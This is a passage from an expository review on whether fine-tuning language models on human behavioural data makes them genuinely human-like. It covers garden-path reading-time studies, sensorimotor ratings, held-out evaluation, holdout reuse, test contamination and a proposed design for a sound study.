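*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Readers first think the girl is feeding the lamb, then slow down at "remained", when they realize that someone fed the lamb to her. Ordinary language models predict some slowdown, but far less than readers show.

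Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 on three types of misleading sentence and tested it on held-out sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the point of slowdown. Training raised the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small predicted at the word after "remained" from 7–19% to 73–83%, depending on the type. Training on one type also improved predictions for the others. A model trained only on sentences like the one above predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", up from 9.6 before training.

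The trained models of every size also fitted reading times better on three collections of ordinary text, which is good evidence that the gains extend beyond the training sentences. The side effects were similar to those in the earlier study. GPT-2 small's perplexity on one collection rose from 53 to 80, and its BLiMP accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.80.

In preliminary runs, however, training raised the predicted slowdown without making "remained" any more surprising. Suppose that ordinary words differ by 4 bits of surprisal and 20 milliseconds of reading time. The regression then assigns 5 milliseconds to each bit, and an extra 6 bits at "remained" predict a slowdown of 30 milliseconds. If the model shrinks the differences between ordinary words to 2 bits, the regression assigns 10 milliseconds to each bit, and the same 6 bits predict a slowdown of 60 milliseconds. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant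 call a causal Goodhart effect. Yoshida and colleagues caught it only because they looked at how the score had risen, and they stopped it by penalising changes in the regression's coefficients.

Yoshida and colleagues also tried the method on a slowdown that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", probably because they have to retrieve "the reporter" from further back. After training on such pairs, the best model captured only 22% of the effect, and most models became worse at predicting reading times for ordinary text. So the method can't fit every pattern, at least with 24 pairs of sentences. But Yoshida and colleagues worry that unrestricted training could produce a model whose surprisals match almost any reading times, in which case a good match would be little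 evidence for surprisal theory.

### Training on ratings of sensation and movement

In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Minghua Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly they experience a concept through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. In each prompt, they gave the model one word and one sense or action and asked for a number from 0 to 5.

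The researchers trained one version of the model on all 11 ratings for 2,358 English words and a second on the six sensory ratings for the Dutch translations. They then had each version rate 1,572 new words and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the pattern of distances between words with the human pattern.

| Model | RSA on English words, all ratings | RSA on Dutch words, sensory ratings |
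|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Trained on Dutch sensory ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The Dutch-trained model also improved on English ratings of actions, from 0.105 to 0.345, although it had trained only on the senses.

A third version was trained on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, but this training barely carried over to the ratings. The model reached only 0.140 on actions and did no better than the original model on five of the 11 ratings.

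Wu and colleagues conclude that training on ratings reorganised the model's semantic space, but the "representations" in their study are lists of the model's numerical answers, not its activations. Representational similarity analysis usually reveals more than a comparison of answers because it examines a system's internal responses. Here it is another way of scoring the same ratings that the training targeted.

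Their main argument for a reorganisation is that the words the model rated most accurately before training were not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.047 for the English-trained model. A simpler change, such as raising every rating by the same amount, could produce that result. Suppose people rate "cup" 1 and "thunder" 4 for hearing, and a model rates them 1 and 2. If training adds 2 to all the model's ratings, "thunder" becomes exactly right and "cup" becomes 2 points too high. The ranking by accuracy has reversed, but the model still rates the two words 1 point apart.

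The improvement in RSA can't come from such a shift alone, because the researchers standardised the ratings first. The pattern of the model's answers became much more like people's. It is unclear whether training changed what the model represents about these words or only how it turns that into ratings. Before training, its ratings for vision correlated with people's at −0.08. A model trained on so much text surely holds some information about which things people see, so it may have had trouble with the question or the scale.

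A language model's answers can be a poor guide to its activations. *Cat, Rat, Meow* compared a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 with people on choices between two words. Distances between the model's activations agreed with the human majority 80% of the time, but its answers when asked to choose agreed 48% of the time, which is about chance. Fine-tuning such a model on human choices could improve its answers a great deal without changing its semantic space much.

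To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could repeat Wu and colleagues' training on a model with public weights. Before fine-tuning, they would try to predict people's ratings of new words from the model's activations with a linear readout. If the readout predicted the ratings about as well as the fine-tuned model did, the information was already in the original model.

### What the transfer supports

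The transfer between languages shows that the model did not just memorise a number for each word, because the test words were new and the training had used the other language. The model must have learned something that depends on meaning, or at least on information that translations share. But the Dutch and English prompts differed only in the word being rated and in the phrase "native speaker of English", which became "native speaker of Dutch". Practice with this prompt, and with how people use the scale, could therefore carry over in full.

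The gain on actions is more surprising, because the Dutch-trained model had no examples of those ratings. It supports the idea that training on one set of human ratings can improve a model's match to related ones. Some of the gain may come from senses and actions that go together, since people taste food and move it with their mouths. The size of the gain for individual actions is also uncertain. For hand actions, the Dutch-trained model reached a correlation of 0.68, but the study gives the original model's correlation as 0.51 in one place and 0.14 in another.

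The failure of the multiple-choice training counts against the broader claim that any training on human knowledge of perception gives a model a more human sense of what words refer to. If every task drew on the same knowledge, improving it through questions should have improved the ratings too. But the comparison is uneven, because the English-trained model had 25,938 examples, about 32 times as many as the model trained on questions, and choosing between four letters gives no practice in using a scale from 0 to 5.

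Testing transfer in the other direction, from ratings to questions about perception, would reveal more about the models that improved. If the rating-trained models also answered these questions better, there would be evidence beyond ratings for the claim that training reorganised their semantic space. If they didn't, the training would have produced models that predict ratings well, which is still useful to psychologists who need estimates for thousands of words.

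## What has to be held out for a measure to stay valid

Questions about perception would test a rating-trained model better than more ratings would, because its training did not aim at them. The same reasoning applies to any human-likeness metric, and it comes down to a short argument:

1. A high score is evidence that a model shares some structure with people only if a model without that structure would probably score lower.
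2. Training on the score makes a high score likely whether or not the model has the structure.
3. A high score after such training is therefore weak evidence of the structure.

As with Centaur's fit, the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of a high score with the structure divided by the probability without it. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 before training, the ratio is 8, and a high score raises confidence in the structure from 50% to 89%. If training raises them to 0.98 and 0.95, the ratio falls to about 1.03, and a high score raises confidence from 50% to only 51%.

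A held-out measure is one that researchers have kept from influencing training or selection. Its ratio can stay close to what it was before training, depending on what they held out.

### Testing the argument

The claim that evidence needs a contrast is hard to dispute but takes work to apply. The 0.1 in the example is the chance that a model without the structure scores well anyway. Researchers can estimate this chance only by building such models and scoring them.

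It is less certain that training makes a high score likely whether or not the model has the human-like structure. Some targets may be too demanding for a model to meet without it. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of this for artificial neural networks. They start from the idea that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are more likely to be alike.

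The proof works backwards through two networks that perform the same task. It first assumes that a linear map turns one network's last-layer activations into the other's. Each unit in the layer before has a bend in its response, such as a threshold below which it outputs zero. A linear map can't create or remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks have to line up, which pairs off their individual units. The argument then repeats one layer further back. The proof requires both networks to be minimal, which roughly means that they have no redundant units, and it can fail for rare combinations of weights.

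A related theorem allows for spare units. If two networks match in the linear sense at two neighbouring layers, the share of units in the earlier layer that have an exact counterpart is at least

m / d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number with which a network of that design could do the task equally well. If a task needs 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 90% have counterparts. If 100 would do, the theorem guarantees only 10%.

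Psych-101 may not be demanding enough for a model of Centaur's size. Oh and Gobet matched Centaur's score on new participants with Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a hundredth as many weights, after giving its adapters 32 columns instead of Centaur's eight. Psych-101 therefore doesn't look like a task with few solutions, though this evidence is only suggestive because the total number of weights isn't the same as m.

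Real networks also match only approximately, and small mismatches can grow. For minimal networks, Yamins and Nayebi's bound on the share of matched units becomes

1 − e² × (L₁ × L₂ × …)² / ((1 − θ)² × d),

where e is the mismatch at the last layer, each L is the most that a mismatch can grow when traced back through one layer, and θ is how accurate a match has to be. Take e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and 1,000 units. If every L is 1, the bound guarantees that 99.9% of units match. If every L is 2, the bound is far below zero after ten layers and guarantees nothing.

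Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that their assumptions still have to be checked against real networks and brains. But their work is a good reason to prefer varied targets, because a shortcut that fits one experiment is less likely to fit a hundred different ones.

A low score after training is still informative. In the example, a trained model fails with a probability of 0.02 if it has the structure and 0.05 if it doesn't, so a failure lowers confidence that it has the structure from 50% to 29%. Centaur's failure to show the horizon effect was damaging because it had trained on that very task. A low RSA score can be less informative, since Yamins and Nayebi show that two networks with the same kinds of unit, but different numbers of copies of each, can get very different RSA scores.

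The argument doesn't rule out that training on human data gives a model the structure. But the trained score would be about as high if training had failed, so only a measure kept out of training can distinguish the two cases. Centaur's better predictions on experiments outside Psych-101 are evidence of this kind.

### Levels of holding out

Researchers can hold out anything from a few people to a whole kind of measurement. Each choice rules out some alternative explanations for a good score but not others.

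| What is new to the model | Explanation this removes | Explanation this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The model memorised individual people's habits. | It learned a shortcut that works for anyone in the same experiment. |
| Items, such as words or gambles | It memorised the usual answer to each item. | It learned how people use the response scale. |
| Cover story | It relied on particular words, such as "spaceship". | It learned a habit that suits this one game. |
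| Task structure | It learned a habit that suits one game. | It learned something common to similar games, such as how often people repeat a choice. |
| Domain | It learned something common to one family of tasks. | It learned the transcript format or very general response habits. |
| Features of behaviour | It matched only the statistics in its loss. | The left-out statistics follow from the trained ones. |
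| Kind of measure | It learned to satisfy one way of scoring. | Both measures reward the same shortcut. |

In its developers' tests, Centaur beat its base model on new participants, a new cover story, a new task structure and a new domain, but the base model is a fairly lenient comparison. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which has a task structure outside Centaur's training, Namazova and colleagues found that a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did. Minghua Wu and colleagues tested their rating-trained models on new words, but with almost the same prompt, so what the models had learned about the scale could carry over. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of what to hold out can matter, since most of the advantage of training on process features disappeared on left-out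 features and on other tasks.

A strong test changes several things at once, because holding out one level doesn't cover the others. Memorisation could still explain a good score on a new kind of measure if it were applied to the same people and items as the training data. Centaur's test on logical reasoning used a new domain, but it still scored predictions made from people's real histories, so it couldn't show how Centaur behaves on its own.

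Testing only on new participants can hide large differences between models. Oh and Gobet compared two Qwen3 models, one with ten times as many weights as the other. Before fine-tuning, the larger model's NLL on Psych-101 was 0.062 lower, but fine-tuning shrank this gap to 0.014. On experiments outside Psych-101, the gap barely changed, from 0.118 to 0.104. The score on new participants had lost most of its usefulness for predicting which model would transfer better. This resembles a Goodhart effect, though it may also reflect a ceiling set by the randomness in people's choices.

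The situations a test should cover depend on what researchers want to claim. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining the range of situations in advance. For an economic game, ten group sizes and five budgets would give 50 versions. If researchers collect human data on a random 15 of these and keep that data out of model selection, the average error on the 15 estimates the average error on all 50, with a calculable margin. This works even if the model has memorised some versions, but it supports no claim about versions outside the 50.

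Predictive accuracy may also be the wrong thing to check. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happened because the model's errors were related to the variables under study. A researcher who wants to use a model to estimate how much a treatment changes behaviour should therefore hold out human estimates of such effects rather than rely on a good NLL.

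### How a held-out measure loses its value

Choosing models by their held-out scores lets the held-out data influence the result, even if no training step uses them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with data in which the variables are unrelated to the label. The data consist of 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, split into a training half and a held-out half. An analyst keeps the variables that correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves, by at least one standard deviation in each. Those variables then vote on the label.

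No method can have a true accuracy above 50% here, but with 500 variables the measured accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%. About 32% of the 10,000 useless variables pass in the training half by chance, and about 16% of those also pass in the held-out half, which leaves roughly 500. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, but combining 500 of them is enough to raise the measured accuracy.

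A developer who compares thirty checkpoints uses the held-out data far less than this. If the thirty were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 0.01, the highest scorer would look about 0.02 better than it is. This bias is smaller when the test set is large, because the errors shrink, and when the checkpoints come from one training run, because their errors tend to be similar. It grows when the developer uses each result to decide what to try next.

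Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns about the held-out data. The analyst never sees these data directly. For each analysis, the program compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of the analyst's fixed budget. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%.

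Limiting the answers to a few yes-or-no replies helps because they can't reveal much about the test data. If a result has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading on fresh data, ten such replies can raise that chance to at most 2¹⁰ in a million, or about one in a thousand. A developer could do this without special software by asking a colleague to keep the test data and say only whether a model has passed.

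Neither method solves the harder problem of shortcuts that work across the whole population. Dwork and colleagues' method keeps an analyst from mistaking a chance pattern in one sample for a real pattern in the population. A shortcut that works for everyone in that population will still score well on a perfectly protected test set.

Published experiments have a different weakness, since a model's pretraining data may include descriptions of them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tests 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions accurately, apply the scoring schemes and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test data to pretraining text, and finds clear evidence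 that models memorise and use that data.

Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one tested the models on new scenarios. Memorisation could therefore explain the results of the other 52, though this doesn't show that it does. The same possibility applies to models that nobody has fine-tuned on human data, so their scores don't automatically justify a ratio of 8.

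One check for contamination is to ask a model for a published result without giving it the data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a version that flags a study as possibly contaminated if the model's guess is within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d. A flag on any single study is weak evidence of contamination, because if a model's guesses had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 13% would land that close by chance. The check can also miss contamination, since a model could have learned the typical pattern of responses without being able to state the effect size.

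Human data released after a model's training is safer to use. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4 on the 2021 round of a long-running US household survey. The model's training data ended in April 2023 and that round became available only in October 2024, so the training data can't have included those answers, although it may have included information about earlier rounds. The same limit applies to a new run of a famous experiment, because the training data may include the usual result even though the participants are new.

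Dates can also help estimate how much exposure matters. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with papers from 2026. If leaked papers were inflating the scores, models released in 2026 should have done better than two models with training data from before that year. The 2026 models did worse, averaging 1.68 against 3.10 on one measure of matching ideas, so leakage is unlikely to explain the scores in that test.

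A measure can also be new to the model and still reward the same shortcut as the training did. What counts is how likely a good result on the second measure is once we know that the trained score is high:

P(good second result | high trained score, structure) / P(good second result | high trained score, no structure).

For Centaur's predictions of response times, which come from its trained choice probabilities, this ratio may be close to 1. Adding more measures of this kind to a list of successes does not make the list much more convincing.

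Oh and Gobet suggest that training on a wider range of experiments would help more than adding participants, and they see Psych-201 as a promising step. They are probably right, but a model trained on all of Psych-201 would need to be tested on a new set of experiments.

### A test across topics and time

Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person through several experiments, so they can't show whether a model has learned how a particular individual thinks. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test that follows individuals in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers, grouped each researcher's papers by topic, and held out the most recent topic for testing. A model reads about the researcher's earlier work and then has to work out the motivation, approach and solution for a paper on the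 new topic.

Their main experiments used the 100 researchers whose papers human experts had annotated. They measured how many words the model's text shared with the real paper. They also had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rate from 1 to 5 how consistent the text was with the researcher's way of thinking. The ratings covered five aspects, including starting premises, preferred strategies and patterns of logic. The table shows the results of training one model on all the researchers' earlier work.

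| Model | Word overlap | Premises | Strategy | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not trained on the papers | 22.1 | 3.03 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the papers | 28.0 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3 8B, not trained on the papers | 23.1 | 3.51 | 3.66 | 3.44 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the papers | 27.2 | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.59 |

Training raised word overlap but lowered nearly all the ratings of consistency. The exception was that Llama became better at avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many researchers at once averages away what is distinctive about each. Anyone who looked only at word overlap would have concluded that training had worked, which shows why it is useful to hold out a different kind of measure.

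The ratings are less reliable. GPT-5.1 had by far the lowest word overlap, 9.5, but the highest ratings, possibly because the judge favours long, detailed answers. Training on papers may have made the trained models write more briefly. Three doctoral students also rated some texts, but these came from GPT-5.1 and a larger Qwen3 model, not from the trained models. The students found successful transfer of a researcher's thinking in at most 4% of cases, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

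Gu and colleagues also compared a model given the researcher's own history with one given somebody else's. The right history gave higher ratings, which they take as a sign that models respond to who the author is. But Gemini 2.5's rating for premises was 3.78 with the right history, 3.54 with the wrong one and 3.81 with none, so most of the gap seems to come from the wrong history misleading the model.

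The time split is based on each researcher's career, not on the date when a model's training data ended. The researchers are well known, so the models may have been trained on some of the test papers. The models evidently couldn't reproduce those papers fully, because their ratings rose considerably when Gu and colleagues showed them the researcher's actual reasoning. Using only papers published after the models' training would rule out prior exposure. It would also help to have the judge rate real papers by other people on the same new topic. If those scored as high as the researcher's own paper, the ratings would not be measuring an individual's way of thinking.

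### A design for a sound study

A developer might train a language model on people's choices between slot machines and claim that it now learns from rewards as people do. Researchers studying this claim should first write down, before seeing any results, which tests they will run, how they will score them and what result would count against the claim. They should also have chosen the checkpoint by then, using other data.

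Researchers need to compare at least three models. The first is the base model without fine-tuning, which shows how well pretraining alone matches people. The second is the same model after training on human choices in games. The third gets the same amount of training from the same base, on transcripts in the same format, but simple programs made the choices. These programs should earn about as much as people do and repeat their choices about as often. If the third model matches people as well as the second, familiarity with the games is enough to explain the match.

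Oh and Gobet trained control models on other kinds of data and report that the results confirmed their gains came from the psychology data, not from fine-tuning in general. Transcripts of simulated players would be a stricter control, because they differ from the human data only in who makes the choices.

The tests should include cases where a human-like model and a shortcut would predict different choices. In ordinary play, people mostly return to machines that have paid out, so choices and rewards are hard to separate. Researchers can separate them by dictating the first few choices, as the horizon task does. Suppose every participant must choose machine A three times and then chooses freely between A and B. The table shows how often three simulated players would then pick A. The gradual learner follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the settings that Namazova and colleagues used, and the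 other two players follow invented rules.

| Results of the three dictated choices | Gradual learner | Player who follows only the last result | Player who repeats the last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win, win | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Miss, miss, win | 54% | 80% | 95% |
| Miss, miss, miss | 25% | 20% | 95% |

Comparing three wins with three misses identifies a player who only repeats the same choice. The middle row is needed to distinguish gradual learning from following the last result. People may not behave like any of these players, so the researchers have to run the same versions with new participants after training has finished. If the model's weights are public, the researchers can also perform interchange interventions on the part of the network that seems to represent each machine's value.

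A test also needs a standard for how close to people a model must be. In the formal version of Feather and colleagues' proposed test, a model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between its distances from people and people's distances from each other, and if its distances aren't systematically larger. Comparing people with each other is a sensible standard, but a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make their test too lenient.

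Fixing a margin in advance avoids rewarding small studies. Researchers might require that the effect of three wins compared with three misses differ by no more than 10 percentage points between the model and people. If people behaved like the gradual learner, 200 participants in each version would give a 95% confidence interval of about 8.5 points either way, so the study would often fail to show that even a nearly perfect model met the requirement. With 1,000 participants in each version, the interval would be about 4 points either way. The model adds no sampling error, because researchers can read its probabilities directly.

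Once the results are public, text about the test may end up in later models' training data, and developers may train on the test itself. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating and redesigning tasks automatically, so that new tests keep replacing old ones. That would make new tasks easier to produce, but each would still need human participants, and the three versions in this example would need 3,000.
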